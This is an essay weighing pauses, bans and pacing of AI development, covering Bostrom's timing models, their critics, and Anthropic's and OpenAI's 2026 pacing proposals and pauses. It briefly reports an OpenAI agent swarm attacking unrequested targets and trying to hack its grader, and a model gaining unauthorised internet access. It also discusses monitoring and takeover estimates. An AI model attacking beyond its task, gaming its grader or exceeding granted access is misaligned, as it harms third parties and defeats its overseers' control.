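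Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that officials can approve models one at a time, because nobody can reliably predict what dangers a model will have. Common Dreams reports their warning that companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". They were criticising Amodei's legislative proposals, but the same objection seems to apply to the charters.

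The bill is far from becoming law. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Republicans are about to lose that control, but President Trump remains in office. He told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. On 30 November, Casar renewed his call for a ban in response to Amodei's plan for pacing.

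### Redirection takes time too

Supporters of delay can reply that changing an industry's aims and owners takes time, and that a pause would give people longer to do it.

Acemoglu and Johnson's own model of successful redirection, renewable energy, took decades. Activists changed how people thought about fossil fuels, and governments then used subsidies and regulation to draw research and investment into alternatives. Germany began guaranteeing generous prices for solar power in 2000, after years of campaigning, but solar didn't become one of the cheapest ways to generate electricity until the late 2010s. If within five years AI companies become too entrenched to change, a redirection that takes twenty years will come too late.

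Redirection can be much faster when people have a narrower goal and already have some power. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. They didn't need a pause in AI development, because they could stop work themselves. But most translators are freelancers who can't shut down an industry, and no single contract would settle who owns the leading models.

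So the reply works for large changes, such as new tax systems or public ownership, but is weak for particular uses of AI that a law or a contract could stop now. The owners would also have the extra time, and a company that already lobbies while it is busy training models could keep lobbying during a pause. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a group that studies AI law, says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

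Redirectors can answer that even if a pause would help, campaigning for one uses up effort they need elsewhere. This objection was probably fair in 2023, when the letter took up much of the public discussion. It is less convincing now that some campaigns combine the two demands. Sanders's data center bill includes conditions on jobs and local consent, so anyone who campaigns for it is also working for redirection. Pull the Plug organised a march in London with PauseAI, and its co-founder Frieda Lurken told Transformer that people don't have to choose between present harms and future ones. One march doesn't show that such an alliance would last, and it could break up if a government offered a safety pause that did nothing for workers or artists.

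### How a ban differs from a pause

People who want to end a project face a different reply, which is that every legal ban lasts only until somebody lifts it. On this view, a ban is just a pause with a different condition for lifting it, so its supporters have no reason to look down on pauses.

The terms "ban" and "delay" largely overlap. Congress can repeal a permanent ban whenever it has the votes. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement includes conditions for lifting the restriction it calls for, yet Bloomberg covered it under the headline *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Even among supporters of the Sanders and Casar bill, not everyone thinks of a ban as permanent. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

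But the condition for lifting a restriction matters a lot in practice, because it determines who has to act. When a two-year pause runs out, its supporters have to get it renewed. If the ban is permanent, the companies have to get it repealed, which in the United States usually takes a majority in the House, 60 of 100 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

A company that expects a pause to end in two years will keep its researchers and chips so that it can resume training. If it expects never to build superintelligence, and would have to dissolve if it tried, it has good reason to put them to other uses, and students have less reason to train for that work. A ban can therefore redirect an industry in a way a short pause can't, if people believe the ban will last. A pause with no end date and a very demanding condition for lifting it, like the one Scher and colleagues propose,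 might have much the same effect.

Sanders and Casar defend their permanent ban mostly on grounds of safety and human control, even though a permanent ban seems to reject the aim itself. If researchers showed that people could control a superintelligence, much of that case for permanence would disappear. Stop AI's concern about mass unemployment would remain, and so would the translator's.

A permanent ban is a poor fit for someone who is still unsure what values AI should have. After ten years of thought, she might decide that some form of superintelligence was worth building, and she would then have to persuade Congress to repeal the ban.

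## The case that delay itself does wrong

Opponents of slowing AI consider the harm to people who have to wait for it, as well as the harm AI may do, which is the main concern of those who support pauses and bans. If pausing AI delays a cure from 2028 to 2030, someone who falls ill in 2028 may die without it. Others stay poor, or in jobs they would gladly leave, for two more years. Opponents conclude that anyone who imposes a delay owes these people a justification.

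### Whose interests count

In his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. How much these deaths weigh against a risk of extinction depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, usually those alive now. An impersonal view also counts future people, including those whose existence depends on what people choose today.

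Suppose a ten-year delay would lower the chance of human extinction from 5 per cent to 4. Among the eight billion people now alive, that would save 80 million lives on average. About 620 million people would die of other causes during the ten years. If AI could have saved even a fifth of them, the delay would do more harm than good on a person-affecting view, but it would probably still be worthwhile on an impersonal view, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing.

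Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on an impersonal view, even a very long delay could be best if it made extinction less likely. In the 2026 paper he considers only people who already exist and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, whereas some critics compare it to Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient, but without it the disease probably will before long. She could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but she might die while waiting. He argues that people who do without superintelligence aren't safe either, because they will all die of something else.

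His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

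(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if the longer life were also twice as good.

### How long to wait for safety

People could also launch later, once safety research has made the launch less dangerous. In Bostrom's second model, each year of research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, while one person in 40 dies each year from ordinary causes. It follows from his equations that waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to

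(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (0.025), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (0.0007), and r is the speed of safety progress. Suppose a launch today would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone and research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, which makes r about 0.105. The formula then gives 0.0243 / 0.1304, or 18.6 per cent. The best time to launch is 9.4 years from now, when the risk will have fallen to that level. About a fifth of the people alive today would die before then, but average life expectancy would be about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

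In this model, the best wait before launch is short if safety research advances quickly, because the work is soon done, or very slowly, because waiting gains so little. If research cut the risk by only 1 per cent a year, the best course would be to launch immediately at a 50 per cent risk.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in several steps. He discounts the future, so that each later year of life counts for 3 per cent less than the year before. Distant centuries then matter less, so there is less reason to hurry. Next he assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, which favours an earlier date. Finally, he lets each extra year count for less the more years a person already has, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. This change favours somewhat more caution. The table shows the best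 waits when research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year.

| Assumptions (each row adds to the one above) | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% yearly discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years count for less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

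Even in the most cautious row on this last point, a launch whose risk starts at 50 per cent goes ahead with about a 21 per cent chance of killing everyone.

The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes that, from the outset, 2.5 per cent of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. Bostrom is right that people have an average of 40 years left, but he spreads the deaths evenly, whereas most people alive today will die well after the next few years.

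### Priority to the worse off

The best launch date varies from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and those who are old or sick may die before the odds improve. Bostrom therefore thinks that prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worst off, favours launching sooner, though he doesn't calculate how much sooner.

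Bostrom considers an opposite view, that life beyond about seventy adds little value. Old people would then have little to gain from superintelligence, while young people would risk losing years they still need, so the best date for developing it would be significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people value old age less because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

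### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's later models separate the time it takes to develop a system from any pause between its completion and its general use. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is ready, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help them.

In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away, and until then research cuts the risk that it will kill everyone by 5 per cent a year. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months, then 25 per cent for another year, and more slowly after that. If the starting risk is 50 per cent, the best pause before launch lasts 1.3 years. If people could also speed up development, they would do best to skip the five years and launch 1.3 years from now. The chance of killing everyone would then be about 26 per cent, compared with about 20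 per cent on the slower schedule, but fewer people would die waiting.

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until the system exists and then being ready to slow down before using it fully. This is nearly the opposite of what the translator needs, because it would leave her union less time to get its law passed. His pause would come when safety researchers could learn the most, but by then the companies would have much more power to resist her demands.

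### How a badly made pause does harm

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If the pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. If governments exempt national security, the work may move from companies to the military, where there is less democratic oversight. Developers in less cooperative countries may carry on. The controls needed to enforce a pause could push governments towards totalitarianism, and a short moratorium could turn into a permanent ban. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these is, and he accepts that even a failed campaign may do some good, for instance by bringing more money to safety research.

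He is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer uses up some of its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new government powers and ends when a competitor catches up. He thinks government moratoria are riskier, and that they are more likely to last too long if a mass political movement against AI brings them about than if officials adopt them for practical reasons.

People who want delay so that the public can organise will disagree with Bostrom here. A developer that pauses until its rival catches up doesn't give the residents next to the planned data center a vote. Some people who think the aim is wrong would also welcome a mass movement stopping the project for good, which Bostrom would count as a failure.

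### Häggström's reply and the 97 per cent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's case for racing ahead abhorrent. He objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade others to care about future generations. Häggström calls Bostrom's promise to deal with future generations later a "deniability clause", because it lets him disown the conclusion if challenged.

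Häggström also thinks Bostrom measures people's well-being and largely ignores what they want. Many people want humanity to continue after their own deaths. He suspects the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Above all, he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

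The charge of deniability seems a little unfair. Bostrom is open about the restriction, and he writes that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. In reply to critics, he added that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics. Still, policymakers may remember the advice about harbors and forget its conditions.

The objection about consent is more serious, and Bostrom's own comparison with surgery illustrates it. Patients decide whether to have an operation, and a surgeon who operated without asking would wrong them even if the odds were good. Bostrom answers that working out the odds can inform a choice without settling who should make it. That is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but it means that even correctly identifying the best launch date wouldn't give a company the right to launch then.

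Some readers took the 97 per cent figure to be a risk that Bostrom finds acceptable. He rejected this in a reply to one of them. The first model, he said, shows only that, under its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to that level. It leaves out much else that matters, including who benefits. The reader answered that the other models also allow very high risks. For example, with a 50 per cent starting risk and safety progress of 5 per cent a year, the best launch date in the second model still carries a 32 per cent chance that everyone dies.

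The reader also asked people to imagine killing 32 per cent of humanity for certain so that the rest could live much longer. Counted in life-years, this is no worse than a 32 per cent chance of killing everyone, and it leaves survivors who can have children. Yet almost anyone would call it horrible. Bostrom replied that actively killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the certain killing would produce a far more unequal result. Both points are fair, but they rely on considerations outside the model.

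### Whether a pause harms people or only fails to help them

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI and is not the Barnett who wrote with Scher, argues that pausing AI would probably do grave harm to billions of living people by delaying medical progress. He also rejects any view that gives each possible future person significant weight, because there could be so many of them that everyone alive today would count for almost nothing.

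Critics answer that failing to help people isn't the same as harming them. A factory that gives people cancer harms them, but a scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure doesn't harm the patients who die without it. Barnett replies that a government which imposes a pause is more like someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation. The surgeon was willing to help, and the patient dies because someone intervened.

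Barnett is right that a ban on research is more than a failure to help. When the United States banned strep A vaccine trials, regulators did more than decline to help the people who died of the disease during the ban. But governments also keep new drugs off the market until companies have tested them. Some patients die before the tests are finished, and most people accept this because an untested drug could hurt many others. Barnett admits that his case for speed depends in large part on the risk from AI being low. The deaths that a pause causes count against it, but whether it wrongs anyone depends on what it protects people from.

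Barnett's comparison leaves the residents beside the data center more acceptable options, since he distinguishes between forcibly blocking progress and choosing not to contribute to it. The town would be choosing not to contribute if it refused to sell its water to the company, but would come closer to blocking if it barred the company from building on land the company owns.

A person-affecting view doesn't rule out slowing AI either. Anyone who cares only about existing people still has to count the translator and the other people alive now who might lose their income or their say in how their country is run.

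The harm a delay does also depends on what people delay. Halting large general models while letting researchers continue with narrow medical systems would put off fewer cures than halting all AI. Bostrom argues that if people became confident that treatments would slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, without superintelligence, they might do best to wait 50 years before launching it. Waiting that long would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. He doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are, although they would change his conclusions a great deal. If people redirected AI research towards ageing and it succeeded, they could justify slowing the rest for much longer.

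### When the project serves only a few

Bostrom's calculations assume that if the launch succeeds, everyone alive gets the longer life. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, smith sfu ca, asks why anyone should expect this. Elites might keep the treatments for themselves, or the treatments might spread slowly or never reach some countries. Bostrom acknowledges that people in the leading country could gain more than others, but his paper sets aside the question of who benefits.

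His first model can easily include it. Suppose a successful launch gives 1,400 years to a share s of the people now alive and leaves everyone else with 40. Average life expectancy after success is then 40 + 1,360s years, and the break-even risk is

1 − 40 / (40 + 1,360s)

| Share of people who benefit | Average life expectancy after success | Break-even risk, averaged over everyone |
|---|---|---|
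| 100% | 1,400 years | 97% |
| 50% | 720 years | 94% |
| 10% | 176 years | 77% |
| 1% | 54 years | 25% |
| 0.1% | 41 years | 3% |

The break-even risk stays high unless very few people benefit, because a few people's extra centuries outweigh everyone else's lost decades in the average. For a person who knows she will be left out, the break-even risk is zero in every row. A launch with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone would reduce her life expectancy from 40 years to 32 and give her nothing in return. If the translator doesn't know whether she will be included, she can read the first column as her own chance of benefiting.

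The project might also make the people it leaves out worse off. If 1 per cent of people got the longer life and everyone else's life became half as good, the average would fall from 40 years at today's quality to the equivalent of about 34. On average, people would then be better off without the launch, even if it were perfectly safe.

Giving priority to the worse off would count against an early launch if the poor shared the risk of dying but gained nothing. Bostrom thinks the poor should want an early launch because they have so much to gain, which would not be true in that case.

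The model also gives a rough value for the gain from correction. Suppose a launch today would serve 10 per cent of people, ignoring the risk of extinction. In the model, about 5 per cent of people would die during a two-year delay, but the delay would raise average life expectancy if it had more than about a 0.6 per cent chance of opening the benefits to everyone.

That is a very low threshold, and it comes from the same enormous lifespans that produced the 97 per cent, so anyone who distrusts one figure should distrust the other. The delay could also make things worse if the owners used it to restrict the benefits to even fewer people. But a person who accepts Bostrom's numbers and expects AI to serve only a few has good reason to wait if waiting has even a small chance of changing that. If it has no chance, the two-year delay lowers the average from 176 years to about 169, and the translator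 gets two more years of income.

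## The case for slowing just enough to steer

Dario Amodei recalls in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He wants AI companies to slow down even though he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI now think people should keep building more capable AI, but only as fast as they can make it safe.

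### Slower, but not stopped

In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Two things persuaded Amodei that developers should slow down all the same. First, progress has been much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the danger if slowing down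 gave them even one or two more years before AI reaches critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment.

Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Second, companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest of these agreements to reach, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be among the hardest. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent.

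When Amodei writes about steering, he mostly means managing AI's risks, which is narrower than changing what AI is for. He argues that the size of those risks depends on which safeguards developers choose, how carefully they train a model, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A company could do all of this well and still build the system the translator fears. Amodei also expects pacing to give the public more time to deliberate, but he treats this as a further benefit, and no part of his plan depends on what the public decides.

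OpenAI gave this benefit more weight a few years ago. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* says a gradual transition would let people "figure out what they want while the stakes are relatively low". That would suit someone who is unsure what values AI should have. But the company was arguing for releasing a series of models early so people could get used to them, which isn't the same as training them more slowly. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), also from OpenAI, came closer to supporting a slower pace. It includes the idea of limiting the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year.

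### Five principles for a law

In November Amodei proposed five principles for a US law that would apply only to frontier companies. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describe the principles and the steps Anthropic has taken on its own.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
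| **Risk assessment** | Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Assesses risks before more powerful training runs |
| **Testing and auditing** | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and officials can block training, internal use or release | Works with government testers in the United States and Britain |
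| **Embedded evaluators** | Outsiders get access like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do | Hosts researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models |
| **Limit on self-improvement** | A much more capable model can't help improve later models for the first 60 to 90 days | Waits 14 days, as an experiment |
| **Pacing** | An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that cross them without matching safety measures | Has delayed its next model by at least six weeks |

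The waiting period is the most unusual of these. Anthropic's engineers already ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Under full recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor without any human involvement. Amodei thinks models can't do this yet but may be able to soon. He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep this loop from accelerating while people study each new model.

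A 90-day wait before researchers can use a new model would slow AI development much more when development is fast. Suppose a company finishes a much better model every six months. Its researchers would have to use the previous model for half of each cycle, so they would progress somewhat more slowly. If AI sped up the work until a better model arrived every two months, the company would finish each model before it was allowed to use the previous one.

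Some forecasters want a much longer wait. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies should use an AI for AI research only if its training ended perhaps nine months earlier. It points out that the public would then probably get each model before the company could use it to build the next. This would help the translator's union, because its members could see what a system does to their work before the company used it to build a stronger one.

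### How far AI should exceed people

Hours after Amodei's November essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own. They proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limit would change over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, OpenAI would look mainly at monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing.

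To measure capability they propose perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity describes how well a language model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each word that actually comes next in a text of N words, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the right word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. At one in five, its perplexity is 5, and a perfect predictor's is 1. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has begun publishing its own progress. But it doesn't show how far a model exceeds people, and Business Standard notes that neither company has defined the point at which a system becomes too capable to deploy.

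Altman and Brockman go further than Amodei by favoring limits on what developers build even if alignment succeeds. They think even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman admits that this is not a natural position for him to be excited about. Such a limit would change the aim of a company that set out to build superintelligence.

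But they don't name anyone who would choose the limit. They write that society must answer the question, while Diario TI notes that their proposal relies on standards agreed among companies and gives government no specific role. The limits would also rise as confidence in safety grew, whereas someone who thinks people should keep doing most of the world's work would want a fixed limit.

### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

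The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* came out in July, before either company's leaders published these plans. It launched with 1,134 signatories, including Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories wrote that people may need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They added that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole frontier.

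Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, the same trap as the ordinary arms race in Grace's games. Altman and Brockman make a similar complaint, writing that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

One solution is to agree in advance on what would trigger a pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, would tie pauses to tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

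The tools for slowing AI could also serve people whose doubts aren't about safety. If governments learn to verify that companies have stopped training, they can enforce a pause won by the translator's union as well as one sought by safety researchers. Whoever controls these tools would still decide when to use them, and the signatories leave that open.

### Protective technology first

The developers' position draws on differential technological development, an idea Nick Bostrom named in 2002. According to this idea, people should speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first.

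Suppose AI that can design dangerous viruses will arrive in 2028, and a method of making vaccines within days will arrive in 2030. People are then exposed for two years. If a general slowdown delays both by two years, people are still exposed for two years, from 2030 to 2032. To close the gap, somebody has to delay only the virus-designing AI or get the vaccines sooner. On this view, a general slowdown helps only if people use the extra time to develop protections.

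Anthropic follows this idea when it moves staff to safety work and exempts that work from its 14-day wait. The AI Futures Project would make it compulsory. In its example, companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable.

Officials would struggle to enforce this, because much research makes models both safer and more capable. The project proposes making companies publish the code and results of their safety research, with some exceptions. A company that used the safety allowance to improve its products would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The project therefore suggests starting with 5 per cent and adjusting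 the rules.

Whether a technology counts as protective depends on the harm people fear. Better security against model theft protects the public from misuse, but it also protects the owners' property and does nothing for the translator. She would want tools that make human translators more valuable, as Acemoglu and Johnson propose, and the residents might want a data center that uses less water. Differential development aimed at those harms would be a form of redirection, but the companies have mostly applied it to security and alignment.

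### What the companies paused in 2026

OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic reported pausing training environments in its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Both pauses involved reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its developers reward good results. The other entries come mainly from the two November essays and news reports about them.

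| Company and time | What stopped | For how long | What the time was for | Who decides on resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, August** | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; the large run waited until 28 August | Stronger controls after the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI |
| **Anthropic, summer** | Higher-risk training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for the environments | Security and alignment | Anthropic |
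| **OpenAI, September** | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | OpenAI's essay gives no length | Safety and security work after a model got unauthorised internet access | OpenAI |
| **Anthropic, autumn** | General release of new frontier models | No fixed end | Safety and security measures | Anthropic |
| **Anthropic, November to January** | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Protecting the model from theft and improving its alignment | Anthropic |
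| **Anthropic, future frontier models** | Using a new model to make later ones more capable | 14 days for each model | Studying the model | Anthropic |

These are mostly the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can't easily check what stopped. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to its best ones. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued small-scale internal development during the pretraining delay.

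Six weeks is a substantial delay among companies that are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei argues, but it is less significant given how fast AI is progressing. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, even if the company stopped all work for six weeks, it would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it would have made in 92 weeks at last year's pace. The estimate is hard to check, since Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons.

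None of these pauses changed what the companies are building AI for. They led to better security, new training methods and closer monitoring, which are all safeguards. Anthropic came closest to redirection when it decided to move dozens of technical employees to safety work, with more than 100 to follow. But its customers and owners' aims stayed the same, and it went public eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. OpenAI postponed its own stock market debut while it worked on safety, according to ABC News, but it still plans to go public.

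The government has also imposed some delays. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. So the government can already stop a company, though here too the concern was what the models could do.

### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who often dissects technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei is sincere but shouldn't be the one to set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic and that the company can revise any part that gets in its way.

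Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have power because the law requires banks to admit them and the government can impose large fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would work beside highly paid employees. If the industry's funders matched those salaries, evaluators would depend on the industry. If evaluators earned a fifth as much, Karpf expects that they would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

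Amodei's November essay partly answers Karpf's objection. Under his proposed law, evaluators would come from the government or need its licence, officials could block a model, and companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He also writes that nobody should rely solely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. Karpf's objection is therefore stronger against what Anthropic does now than against the law Amodei wants. It still applies to how such a law gets written, because in October Anthropic backed an industry draft that would have overridden some state AI laws. Amodei's essay says a federal law mostly shouldn't do that.

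Even some elected officials have asked the companies to take the lead. In a letter dated 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). They want the companies to work together until progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. The residents beside the planned data center would have no part in that agreement. Replacing the companies' evaluators with independent ones wouldn't give the residents a say either, because the evaluators would check whether the AI is safe, not whether anyone has agreed to it.

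### Rules that shut out competitors

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, suspects that the companies want rules to hold back their rivals. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported. When Amodei and Altman called for pacing in September, he answered "go ahead". According to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are far enough ahead to slow the frontier themselves, without a cartel or new rules for companies well behind them.

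This is a fair challenge to any company that says it is frightened of its own models. The pauses show that companies can slow down alone for a few weeks, but a year would be harder. If Amodei is right that American companies are only a few months apart, a company that stopped for a year would no longer be at the frontier, and its competitors would set the pace. Sacks suggests that the two leaders agree not to build superintelligence, and tells them to stop pretending they need antitrust law suspended to do it. Amodei thinks some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Altman said OpenAI could begin work on safety without waiting for an exemption, which is true of its own safeguards but doesn't settle whether competitors may legally agree to hold back.

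Whether the rules would hurt smaller companies depends largely on the threshold at which they apply. Amodei says they would apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies, and Jack Clark has argued that simple rules with thresholds can protect startups. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account, includes the objection that draft legislation circulated by Anthropic would cover any model trained with at least 10^25 operations, when today's frontier models use about a hundred times more. The rules in California and New York start at 10^26. If the objection is accurate, the draft would cover models well below the frontier, but lawmakers could fix that by raising the threshold.

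The translator has her own reason to worry about a cartel, since she fears that a few companies will own most of her profession's work. Sacks's alternative wouldn't help her much, because the same two companies would lead the field even without the rules. But he concedes that pacing would create "breathing room" for a more intelligent conversation about regulation. She could use that time to campaign for Bernie Sanders's proposals, for example, though Sacks would be disappointed if she did.

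### Whether careful work is enough

Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of what Amodei proposes but doubts the belief behind it, that developers can make the risks acceptable by working very well and with moderate caution. He calls this the "operational excellence" theory and complains that Amodei asserts it without argument. Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic can't build AI safely, but he doesn't explain how he would find that out in time.

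Mowshowitz also objects to the "race to the top", Amodei's hope that a leading company with good safety practices will push others to copy them. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says the companies then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz likes this, but a leading company also speeds up the field, as Amodei admits, and if its standards are still far too low, the others will be racing to match a level that isn't safe enough.

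To illustrate how much danger careful pacing might leave, researchers at the AI Futures Project imagine that AI would have a 75 per cent chance of irreversibly taking over if development went at full speed. They suppose that good regulation could reduce this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Each of three companies could then run a risk of roughly 1 per cent a month. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The AI figures are only an illustration, but anyone who believed them would have good reason to ask for more than pacing if other countries could be brought to slow down too.

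Amodei's best answer is that developers learn most from the powerful models they already have, so careful work on them should show how dangerous the next ones will be. That seems reasonable for dangers that show up in testing. Mowshowitz asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country joined. If so, he would be objecting to a pause mainly because of rivals. Otherwise, he would need to defend his confidence that people can build superintelligence safely.

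Mowshowitz concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, "leaving the economic and social impacts". Amodei lists serious economic disruption among AI's risks, but none of his five principles deals with jobs, wages or ownership.

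## Whether postponing a harm makes it smaller

Postponing a harm can be valuable even if the harm still happens. A doctor who cures a child of meningitis may give her seventy more years, and nobody thinks the cure is pointless because she will eventually die. "When you save a life, you are simply postponing death to another point," the bioethicist John Harris told Live Science. He concludes that the reasons for saving lives are also reasons for extending them as far as possible. Critics of a pause often say that it only changes when a harm happens, and that a harm in 2030 is as bad as the same harm in 2028, but the same objection could be made to medicine.

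Murder brings a death forward instead of postponing it. Every victim would have died eventually, but no court accepts that as a defence, even if the victim had only a month to live. The murderer takes the time the victim had left, which would be no loss if the time before a harm were worth nothing.

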